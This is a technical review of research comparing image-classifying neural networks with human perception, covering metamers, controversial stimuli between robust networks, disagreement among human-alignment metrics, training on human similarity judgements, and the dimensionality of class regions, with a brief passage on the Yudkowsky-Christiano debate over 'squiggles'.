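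Feather and colleagues tested networks trained on images with altered textures, which makes a network rely more on shape, and found that these networks' metamers were no easier to recognise. Shape bias, one of the measures on which image generators look very human, is therefore a poor guide to what else a network ignores. Training without labels made some metamers from the middle layers clearer, but those from the last layers remained close to unrecognisable.

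Metamers from all five adversarially trained networks in the main experiments were more recognisable than those from ordinary networks with the same design. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect, so the benefit came from aiming the changes at the network's weaknesses. Even so, people recognised metamers from the late layers of every adversarially trained network less often than natural photographs. People chose from 16 labels, which makes recognition look better than it is because they can sometimes pick the right label for a badly distorted image.

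The team also added an image prior, a smoothness term, to the search for an ordinary network's metamers. This made the metamers easier to recognise, but adversarial training helped more. Smoothness alone therefore doesn't explain why robust networks have clearer metamers.

### Robustness and what a network ignores

Across all the image networks in the main experiments, more robust networks had more recognisable metamers, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But most of this correlation came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two networks with changes to their early processing were about equally robust, yet one had much more recognisable metamers than the other. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training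 other than robustness itself makes metamers more recognisable.

Robustness and recognisable metamers are different requirements. A robust network must give the same label to images that look almost the same to people. A network passes the metamer test if people give the same label to images that produce the same response in the network. A classifier that outputs "cat" for every picture is robust but fails the metamer test, because all images are metamers at its output. A program that copies its input passes the test, since each image's only metamer is itself, but it recognises nothing. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of human-like vision, while failing it is strong evidence of a difference.

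Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Other networks, too, generally mislabelled the metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across networks and layers, the metamers that people recognised were the ones that other networks labelled correctly. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

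People might have quirks of their own, but finding them would require access to a brain's internal responses. Feather and colleagues doubt that every system that recognises things must have such quirks, because changing a network's training or design greatly reduced them.

### How the search can decide the result

Earlier researchers had used similar methods and reached opposite conclusions about whether late layers respond to images as people do. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, traced much of the conflict to the loss used in the search. With *g* for the network's internal response and *x*ₜ for the photograph to match, the loss is

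$$\frac{\|g(x_t)-g(x)\|}{\|g(x_t)\|}+\lambda R(x)$$

The first term makes the new image produce the same response as the photograph. The second, *R*, favours some of the matching images over others. The team tried leaving *R* out, using it to favour smooth and natural-looking images, and using it to make the result look as different as possible from the photograph. They measured this difference with LPIPS, the network-based measure of similarity that Srinivas and colleagues used for gradients.

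Their alignment score is the share of results that look closer to the photograph than to the noise the search started from. The table gives each network's score for the next-to-last layer, using LPIPS in place of human judgments, and its accuracy under attack.

| Network | Robust accuracy | No extra term | Favouring natural images | Pushing away from the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 | 50.9% | 63.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
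| CIFAR-10, robust VGG-16 | 48.4% | 0.3% | 41.4% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.1% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | 38.8% | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.3% | 0.0% |

The search used to make the images can change how much of people's perception a network appears to share, even when the network stays the same. If the search favours natural images, an ordinary network can appear to share some of it, while a search that favours the opposite makes almost any network appear to share none. Nanda and colleagues recommend leaving out the extra term that sets this preference when comparing models, because it can hide or exaggerate the differences between them.

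LPIPS is a rough substitute for human judgment here. People matched 99.5% of the robust ImageNet ResNet-50's images from the plain search to the photograph, compared with about 54% for LPIPS. The team trusted LPIPS for comparing networks because it ranked them similarly to people. But the team did not test people on images from the search that pushed appearance away from the photograph. That search worked directly against LPIPS, so some of its near-zero scores may reflect weaknesses in LPIPS. The robust ResNet-50's example in the paper looks nothing like the photograph, though, so those weaknesses don't explain all of the low scores.

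The score of 99.5% doesn't conflict with the weaker recognition that Feather and colleagues found. People in the study by Nanda and colleagues only had to say whether an image looked more like a particular photograph or more like random noise, which is easier than naming the object without seeing the photograph. A blurred outline with the right colours could be enough to match the image to the photograph.

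The two robust CIFAR-10 networks in the table are more revealing than the ImageNet ones. They had the same adversarial training and their robust accuracies are within three points of each other, yet the ResNet-18 scored 63.3% in the plain search and the VGG-16 scored 0.3%. People matched 96% of the ResNet-18's images to the photograph, but only 39% of the VGG-16's. A network's design can therefore matter a great deal even when robustness hardly changes.

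### Letting two models disagree

A test of shared concepts needs to compare labels across many kinds of image, including unusual ones. Natural photographs are a poor choice for this, because good models label nearly all of them correctly. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore searched for images that two models confidently assign to different classes. If model 1 should answer 3 and model 2 should answer 7, a simple score for an image *x* is

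$$\min\{\,p_1(3\mid x),\; p_2(7\mid x)\,\}$$

The score is high only if both models are confident in different answers, so at least one of them must disagree with people, whatever people see. An ordinary attack relies on the assumption that a small change to the image doesn't alter the correct label. This search doesn't need that assumption, so it can change the image by any amount.

The team started from noise and made controversial images for every pair of nine digit classifiers and every pair of seven CIFAR-10 classifiers. When both models in a pair had ordinary training, the images usually meant nothing to people. In tests with 30 people on digits and 60 on CIFAR-10, models trained partly or wholly to model images predicted human judgements best overall. The adversarially trained networks came second on CIFAR-10, and on the controversial images alone they did about as well as the best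 model.

No model predicted a person's answers as well as other people's answers did. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte said that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong" in *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), a Zuckerman Institute interview about later work on the method.

### Four robust networks and 1,008 images

The 2020 search for images that two robust networks classify differently often produced unrecognisable ones. Such images do reveal a fault, but classifiers aren't trained to tell a cat or a horse from a meaningless pattern, only from each other. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), Itay Reznik, Moshe Sipper, Raz Lapid and Tal Golan searched only among images from BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, to test more fairly where the networks divide one category from another.

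They chose four adversarially trained ImageNet networks with high robust accuracy, two convolutional and two transformers. For each pair of networks and each pair of classes *A* and *B*, they adjusted the generator's input to minimise

$$-\log p_1(A\mid x)-\log p_2(B\mid x)$$

This loss is near zero only if the first network is almost certain of *A* and the second is almost certain of *B*. The search tried 22 images at a time and moved towards the ones that scored best, for up to 500 rounds. It used no gradients, so gradient masking could not have affected it.

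The eight classes were a bird, a frog, a golden retriever, a lion, a container ship, a garbage truck, a race car and a military plane. There are 56 ways to assign two different classes to a pair of networks, one to each. With six pairs of networks and three images for each combination, the target was 1,008 images. Eight runs per combination were enough to find 991 of them, so disagreements of this kind are easy to find.

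Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, with no time limit, and every image got ten judgements. They chose between the two classes the networks had given and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often each network agreed with people on images designed to make it and another network disagree. Robust accuracy in the table is for AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people |
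|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |

When two networks give opposite answers to a two-way question, every human answer matches exactly one of them, so their scores must average 50%. The four figures in the table also average 50%, and would have averaged about 50% however human-like the networks were. The figures therefore don't show that all four networks are no better than a coin toss.

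A single network could still have scored much higher than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose judgements followed one of the networks, with realistic disagreement among the people, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. The other three would have had to average about 38%. In the real data, no network stood out. The most uneven split in people's answers within any pair was 57.9% to 42.1%, and no split differed significantly from an even one.

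People mostly agreed on what the images showed, so uncertainty doesn't explain the even split. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. Even on images that all ten people labelled the same way, the networks' agreement with people ranged only from 45.3% to 54.5%. For each of these images, one of the two networks was wrong, and since no network was consistently right, all four made many such errors.

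A finer comparison considered how confident people and networks were. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10, both significantly above zero. The two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero. The convolutional networks' responses therefore slightly resembled people's, even on images built to expose the networks' errors.

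### Networks that the search did not target

A network's agreement with people is more informative on images that were made without it, because the 50% rule does not apply to them. When the team tested each of the four networks on images made from pairs of the other three, agreement rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. For 17 other robust networks from a public leaderboard, agreement ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% and averaged 67.3%. Two people who judged the same image agreed 81.3% of the time on average.

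The rise for untargeted networks suggests that many of the errors were specific to individual networks, as metamers had suggested. But a gap of 14 points remained between the 17 networks and people, so some of the mismatch is common to robust networks. Two of the 17 came from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who had reported that one can tell whether a network is robust by looking at its gradients. Those two also agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

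The choice of images probably widens this gap. The team searched for images on which robust networks disagree, but not for images on which people disagree. The 17 further networks resemble the targeted ones in design and training. For the same networks, the gap might be smaller on unusual images chosen without using any network.

Among the 17 networks, agreement did not correlate significantly with size, clean accuracy or robust accuracy. The study included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training improves agreement. The tests by Golan and colleagues suggest that it does, since people tended to agree with the adversarially trained model when the search paired it with an ordinary one. Feather and colleagues similarly found a clear difference between robust and ordinary networks but no reliable trend among the robust ones.

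All the networks were also trained to resist the same kind of change, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Gaziv and colleagues used ℓ2 training and found that networks with ℓ∞ training were much less effective at steering people's answers. The leaderboard's networks may therefore not represent what robust training can achieve.

### Shared sensitivities without shared boundaries

The success with small changes and the failure on controversial images are compatible. Suppose two numbers, *x* and *y*, describe an image. A person labels it "dog" if *x* is positive and "cat" otherwise. One network labels it "dog" if *x* + *y* is positive, and another does so if *x* − *y* is positive. Natural photographs all lie near (1, 0) or (−1, 0), where the person and both networks agree. Both networks are also robust, because an attacker must move an image at least 0.71 from either point to change either network's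 answer.

Suppose we now attack the first network at (−1, 0), a cat. Following the network's gradient raises *x* and *y* equally, and the network's answer changes after a distance of 0.71. The person's answer changes after 1.41, twice as far, as in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment. If the attack continues to a distance of 3, the person clearly sees a dog. The network and the person are both sensitive to *x*, so a large enough attack on the network also changes the person's answer.

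A search for images on which the two networks disagree would find ones such as (0.5, 2) and (−0.5, 2). The first network labels both as dogs, and the second labels both as cats. A person sees a dog in the first image and a cat in the second, so each network agrees with the person on one of the two images. The networks' decision boundaries are tilted 45 degrees from the person's, in opposite directions. This tilt has little effect on the labels near natural photographs but a large effect at *y* = 2.

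The metamers are also consistent with this account. The first network's score is −1 for both (−1, 0) and (1, −2), so it treats them as the same cat. The person sees a dog in the second image, and the other network also classifies it as a dog. A feature that only one network confuses with *x* produces metamers that both people and other networks classify differently from the original.

Real images vary in far more than two ways, but the example shows why adversarial training leaves such errors in place. Reznik and colleagues point out that this training does not directly specify where category boundaries should lie far from the training photographs. A robust network's gradients can therefore lead to features people recognise even when the network combines those features differently from people.

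### Whether training can remove the odd boundaries

In their 2018 exchange, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano discussed whether better training would eventually remove such errors. Yudkowsky used "squiggles" to mean inputs that look typical but break people's intended labelling. He did not think any practical amount of extra computing power would remove them. He also predicted that, by the time people tried to build human-level AI with machine learning, every competitive form of supervised learning available would still have squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find.

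Christiano hoped that adversarial training would work with larger networks and more data. He based this hope on a guess that labeling every altered version of a photograph correctly requires a larger network than labeling most photographs correctly. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Zack M. Davis, who quotes the exchange in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), read the results of Gaziv and colleagues as a clue in Christiano's favour. Like Fort, he reasoned that if an attack on a network also changes what people see, the network has not made a mistake that people would avoid. He concluded that squiggles may come mostly from patterns people can't see and from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and that better methods could remove them. He described his own eyes as inexpert and thought it might be too early to decide.

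The essay illustrates the role of geometry with an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell apart points on two nested spheres in many dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million new points. Yet its learned boundary was a stretched sphere that lay inside the inner sphere in some directions and outside the outer one in others. The boundary was wrong in most directions, but random points almost never landed where the network would misclassify them.

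The later results weaken Davis's reading more than Christiano's prediction, because Christiano wrote about altered versions of natural images, whereas Reznik and colleagues used images that could lie far from any photograph. Adversarial training might one day make networks correct near every photograph and still leave squiggles elsewhere. But the distant images are the ones that matter for the argument about alignment, since Yudkowsky worried about a powerful search that can reach any image. The search that defeated these four networks tried at most about 11,000 images per run, far fewer than a powerful intelligence could try.

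No test has yet settled the disagreement. The largest of the 21 networks has about 198 million parameters, and all 21 learned to resist small changes of one kind. Larger networks did not agree with people more, but the comparison covers a narrow range of sizes and mixes different training methods. It also can't show what much more data or a different training objective would do. Yudkowsky's prediction has held for these networks, which is some evidence for it but does not establish that the squiggles are permanent.

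In a comment on the essay, one reader suggests that adversarial training treats only the symptoms of an underlying difference in how networks and people generalise. The reader also worries that people's judgements may contain adversarial examples, which would make them an unreliable source of labels for extreme cases. Gaziv and colleagues' results support that worry.

A more direct test of the dispute would add controversial images, with the labels people gave them, to a network's training data and then run the search again. Reznik and colleagues have published their images and 10,080 human judgements, which would be enough for a small test. If Christiano is right about capacity and data, new disagreements should become steadily harder to find as both grow, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, a stronger search should keep finding them.

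## Whether measures of human alignment agree with one another

Robust networks looked fairly human-like when Gaziv and colleagues used them to steer people's answers, but much less so on the controversial images in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Researchers have many other ways to score how human-like a model is, and the correlations between them are low, so a good result on one is little evidence about the rest.

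### Choosing the odd one out

Some measures compare judgements of similarity instead of labels. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that differs most from the other two. A network can take the same test without extra training, because it already turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation. Researchers calculate how similar two pictures are by multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the products. The network's choice is the picture left out of the most similar pair.

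Suppose a network represents each picture with two numbers, for how animal-like and how green it is. A lizard gets (1, 2), a leaf (0, 2) and a brown dog (1, 0). The similarity is 4 for lizard and leaf, 1 for lizard and dog, and 0 for leaf and dog, so the network picks the dog as the odd one out, while most people would pick the leaf. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) describes a real classifier with this fault, which placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their similar texture, colour or background.

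The network in the example already has the information it needs but gives too much weight to colour. Doubling the first number and halving the second turns the lists into (2, 1), (0, 1) and (2, 0). The lizard and dog now have a similarity of 4, and the lizard and leaf have a similarity of 1, so the leaf becomes the odd one out.

THINGS, a widely used collection of such judgements, contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about photographs of 1,854 objects. Guessing would predict a third of these answers, and even an ideal model could predict only about 67% because people disagree with one another.

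### Weak agreement among measures

Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, asked whether a model that does well on one measure also does well on others. Most of their data came from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares networks with recordings from primate brains and with the behaviour of people and monkeys. Across 80 models with scores on all 69 measures, the average correlation between measures was 0.198. Some pairs were negatively correlated, so models that looked more human on one measure tended to look less human on the other.

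A smaller comparison of 42 models added the odd-one-out task and a measure of whether models use the same image regions as people. The odd-one-out scores correlated more strongly with similarity to V1, a brain area that responds to simple features such as edges, than with other measures of behaviour. Agreement on image regions had no significant correlation with any other measure, but the significance threshold was so strict that, with 42 models, a correlation of almost 0.5 would not have reached it.

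Ahlert and colleagues conclude that human alignment may have several dimensions, assuming that the measures are sound. Noise could also explain part of the disagreement between measures. If two measures have a true correlation of 0.4, but only half the variation in each reflects real differences between models, the observed correlation will be about 0.2.

Averaging the scores does not solve the problem. The two models at the top of Brain-Score ranked only 71st and 75th on the brain recordings, because the behavioural scores vary more and so dominate the average. Averaging each model's ranks instead of its scores produced an order that correlated at only 0.47 with the old one.

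Single scores can also fail to distinguish between models. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites an earlier finding that very different network designs can match brain recordings about equally well. The paper proposes a more demanding test of whether a network's layers match brain regions in the same pattern as those regions match one another.

The measures disagree even when the models share a design. When Chang Ortega and colleagues varied only the generative share of one model's training, the most human-like setting depended on the measure.

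### Human-likeness and resistance to attacks

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Hoak, Li and McDaniel asked whether human-like models are harder to fool. They took the Brain-Score results of 144 ImageNet models on 105 benchmarks and attacked each model with AutoAttack. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each benchmark group's average score explained.

| Group of benchmarks | Attack at 0.25/255 | Attack at 0.5/255 | Attack at 1/255 |
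|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering tests | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

None of the relationships at 1/255 was statistically significant. The engineering tests, which had the closest link to robustness, mostly measure accuracy on ordinary and distorted images, so they hardly count as measures of human-likeness. The budgets were also tiny compared with the usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet, which is 4/255. The team chose them so that the models' scores would differ, because a stronger attack would have reduced most of the scores to zero.

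Individual benchmarks correlated more strongly with robustness than the averages did, and several of the strongest concerned texture. At the largest budget, the brain measure with the strongest positive correlation was similarity to recordings from V2, the area after V1, while the animals viewed natural textures. The strongest engineering benchmarks were tests of shape bias, in which shape and texture conflict. In an earlier version of the paper, with 118 models, Hoak and colleagues reported that the six benchmarks most closely tied to robustness all concerned texture. In that version's conclusion, they describe these benchmarks as measuring a preference for texture over shape, but several of them reward a preference for shape.

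The strongest correlations are strong only relative to the others. The paper's chart of them runs from about −0.4 to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 explains 16% of the variation. With 105 benchmarks and three budgets, about 16 of the 315 correlations would pass the usual 5% test by chance alone.

Hoak and colleagues also found that the robust models had similar scores across the benchmarks, while the vulnerable models' scores were scattered. They infer that certain kinds of alignment lead to robustness. But some of their models were adversarially trained, and that training could have produced both the robustness and the similar scores.

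Deliberately changing a model's alignment is a better test of causation. According to *Monkey upload*, earlier projects trained the first layers of networks to match V1 recordings and mostly reported better accuracy and more resistance to attacks and common distortions. However, Hoak and colleagues suspect that gradient masking exaggerated the robustness reported for seven brain-inspired networks that begin with a simulated V1. They had to leave these networks out of their study because AutoAttack could not run properly on them.

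### Features that people can interpret

A network could also count as human-like if people can understand its internal features. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026) tested whether people could do this for six vision transformers. Two had ordinary training on labelled photographs. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) are foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images before people adapt them to many tasks.

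The team used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each model's final representation. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heat maps of where it was active, and an artificial image made to activate it. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

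People scored 86 at locating the features of the larger ordinary model and between 71 and 80 for the four foundation models, on a scale where chance is 50. Their descriptions of the foundation models' features also fitted the images less well. Their confidence was a poor guide to their performance, since they were on average most confident about DINOv2's features but were worst at locating them and agreed least about what those features meant.

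The team then checked which properties of a model went with interpretable features. The table gives the correlations for the clicking task.

| Property of the model | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Features active in small regions | 0.91 | 0.011 |
| Coarse similarity judgements, THINGS | 0.84 | 0.036 |
| Coarse similarity judgements, Levels | 0.71 | 0.110 |
| Fine similarity judgements, Levels | 0.20 | 0.705 |
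| Fine similarity judgements, NIGHTS | −0.41 | 0.418 |
| Agreement with people on image regions | 0.14 | 0.798 |

Coarse judgements compare things from different broad categories, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass, while fine ones compare things such as two species of butterfly. Levels and NIGHTS are other collections of human judgements. The results for the written descriptions were similar. A model can therefore use the same parts of a photograph as people do but represent them with features that people find hard to understand.

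The study's many participants make each model's score more precise, but the correlations are across only six models. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant, so 0.84 is significant and 0.71 is not. A rough 95% interval for the 0.84 correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.98. For agreement on image regions, the interval runs from −0.76 to 0.85, so a strong link is still possible there. The paper also reports more than two dozen such correlations, which makes it more likely that one or two were significant by chance. The finding about coarse similarity is plausible, but testing it properly would require more models.

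Colin and colleagues also found that the testing method can reverse a ranking. In an earlier study by other researchers, people saw images that did and did not activate a feature, then chose which of two new images would activate it. They scored 83% on a ResNet-50 and 80% on a transformer. Colin and colleagues repeated the test with almost uninformative examples of what activated the feature, and people still scored 60.0% and 53.6%, probably by working out what the feature was not about. Relative to these baselines, people scored higher on the transformer than on the ResNet-50.

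### Training on human similarity judgements

Muttenthaler and colleagues gave several networks human-like similarity structure by training them on it, a method they call AligNet. It has three stages:

1. *Make a teacher.* They took SigLIP, which learned from matched images and text, and fitted a linear adjustment to its representations, much like the doubling and halving in the lizard example. This raised its accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. They fitted the adjustment to estimated probabilities of human answers, so that the teacher would also learn where people are unsure.
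2. *Generate judgements.* The teacher grouped the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters. The team drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's similarities for each triplet.
3. *Train the students.* They fine-tuned other networks to give the same answers as the teacher, with a penalty that kept their weights close to the original ones.

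In the third stage, each network uses softmax to turn the similarities of the three pairs into probabilities that each pair is the most similar. With similarities of 4, 1 and 0, the first pair gets 94%. Training makes the student's probabilities less extreme, then reduces the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. The student therefore learns how clear the choice is as well as which pair to choose.

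The team tested the students on the Levels dataset, a new set of odd-one-out judgements it collected from 473 people. The table gives the range of accuracy across the networks.

| Pictures in the triplet | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broad categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| One category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one class, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

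The students' scores on broad categories exceed the agreement among people because the test compares a network with the majority answer. A majority vote removes individual quirks, so a network can match the majority more often than a typical person does.

AligNet also raised the correlation between a network's uncertainty and how long people took to answer. For broad categories, the correlation rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5. The networks also improved on other kinds of similarity tasks, such as arranging pictures on a screen so that similar ones are close together, so the gains from training were not limited to one test.

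The paper also reports better robustness to natural changes in the images. One set of tests, BREEDS, trains a classifier on some members of a broad category, such as certain breeds of dog, and tests it on others. Another, ImageNet-A, contains photographs that models tend to get wrong. Its makers call them "natural adversarial examples", but no attacker has altered them. AligNet improved every network's accuracy on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 percentage points. The paper reports no attacks within a perturbation budget.

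Similarity judgements on ordinary photographs couldn't reveal weakness to such attacks, because a network's judgements could match people's perfectly and the network could still be easy to fool. Suppose the adjusted network in the lizard example has a third number, equal to 100 times the strength of a faint pattern of static. Ordinary photographs don't contain the pattern, so their third number is zero and every odd-one-out answer stays the same. Suppose also that a classifier outputs "animal" when the first number exceeds the third. The lizard's list is (2, 1, 0), so the classifier is right. Adding the pattern at a strength of 0.05 changes the list to (2, 1, 5), which makes the classifier wrong.

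### Counting the dimensions of a class

Networks and people can also be compared by how wide a range of images each would call a cat. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli define a network's region for a class as all the images it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled each region by running their gradient search from random static, then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways.

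The *participation ratio* measures how evenly the samples spread over different directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions of spread, it is

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\dots}$$

Variances of 4, 4 and 0 give 64/32 = 2. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give only 1.4, because most of the spread lies in one direction. So a low value doesn't mean the images vary in only a few ways.

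The *two-nearest-neighbour* method estimates dimension from the distances between samples. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. In *d* dimensions, this ratio exceeds 2 with probability 2⁻ᵈ, which is 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a flat surface and about 1/1000 in ten dimensions. The method needs an enormous number of samples when the dimension is high, so for networks it gives only a lower bound.

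The figure of about 3,060 dimensions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is a participation ratio, while the neighbour estimate was at least 500. For photographs of a class, the two estimates were about 10 and 20. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

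They argue that this is why adversarial examples exist. If the region for "cat" fills nearly all of the space, some part of it will lie close to any picture of a dog. In a simplified model, the region is an ellipsoid with *d* dimensions and typical radius *R*, inside a space of *D* dimensions. Its expected squared distance from a random image is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\Big)^2$$

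For CIFAR-10, the first term is 509 when the region has 20 dimensions and 2 when it has 3,060. The second term depends on the region's size, so a high dimension brings a region close to other images only if the region is also wide. If *R* is close to zero, even a region with all 3,072 dimensions is at a squared distance of 512, about as far away as a single point.

### Eighteen networks

If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have regions with fewer dimensions. The 18 CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested fit this prediction, although nobody had trained them to reduce the dimension. The regions with fewer dimensions were also farther from random static. The regions of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions by participation ratio and about 150 by the neighbour estimate.

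Confidence may explain part of the trend. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often over 95% confident. A threshold of 90% therefore selects a more extreme set of images for a robust network, and that set might have fewer dimensions for this reason alone.

The samples looked more like real objects as the dimension fell. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratios ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000, and none of the samples was recognisable. For a network with 71%, the horse, dog and deer samples looked like those animals and had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. The search used no image prior, so the shapes must have come from the network. However, the team judged the samples by eye, and the main directions in which the robust networks' samples varied matched those of real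 photographs only slightly better than chance.

### A prompt that means nothing

CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so Salvatore and colleagues defined its region for a caption as all images whose representation has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the caption's. For captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio was over 135,000 and the neighbour estimate was at least 3,450. The region for a control caption of random letters had about the same dimension, and its samples looked like the same kind of noise.

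The control shows that CLIP can have an enormous region for something it has no concept of, so the dimension alone can't show whether CLIP has a concept of a bedroom. The threshold also makes the result hard to interpret. Real photographs typically reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with simple captions, so the threshold excludes most photographs of bedrooms from CLIP's region for "bedroom".

### A cat with noise on it is still a cat

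The comparison with people has a larger problem. Salvatore and colleagues use photographs to represent all the images that people would call a cat, but people also recognize cats in images that no camera would produce. They still see a cat when faint noise is added to a clear photograph of one, however the noise changes the 3,072 pixel values. Strictly speaking, the set of images they would call a cat therefore has 3,072 dimensions too.

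That objection matters less for the participation ratio, which gives little weight to small variations. Suppose each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, varies across cat photographs with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the participation ratio is 10. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 raises the ratio only to 10.3. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, as large as the variation among the photographs, raises it to about 40, still far below 3,060.

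Other unusual cat pictures could change the participation ratio more. If a cat filled a quarter of each image and full-strength static covered the rest, the ratio would be about 234 under the same assumptions, close to the figure for the most robust networks. If people could still recognise the cats at that size, these pictures would belong to the human set as much as photographs do. The figure of 10 and any claim about how far robust networks are from people therefore depend on which acceptable images one samples.

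The paper doesn't discuss noisy or otherwise altered images of cats, and the team tested no people. An appendix reports that the distances to a network's region are similar whether the search starts from photographs or from static, but the team didn't repeat the dimension estimates starting from photographs.

The evidence against ordinary networks doesn't depend on the figure for humans. These networks are over 90% confident that their samples show a cat or a truck, but people would see only static.
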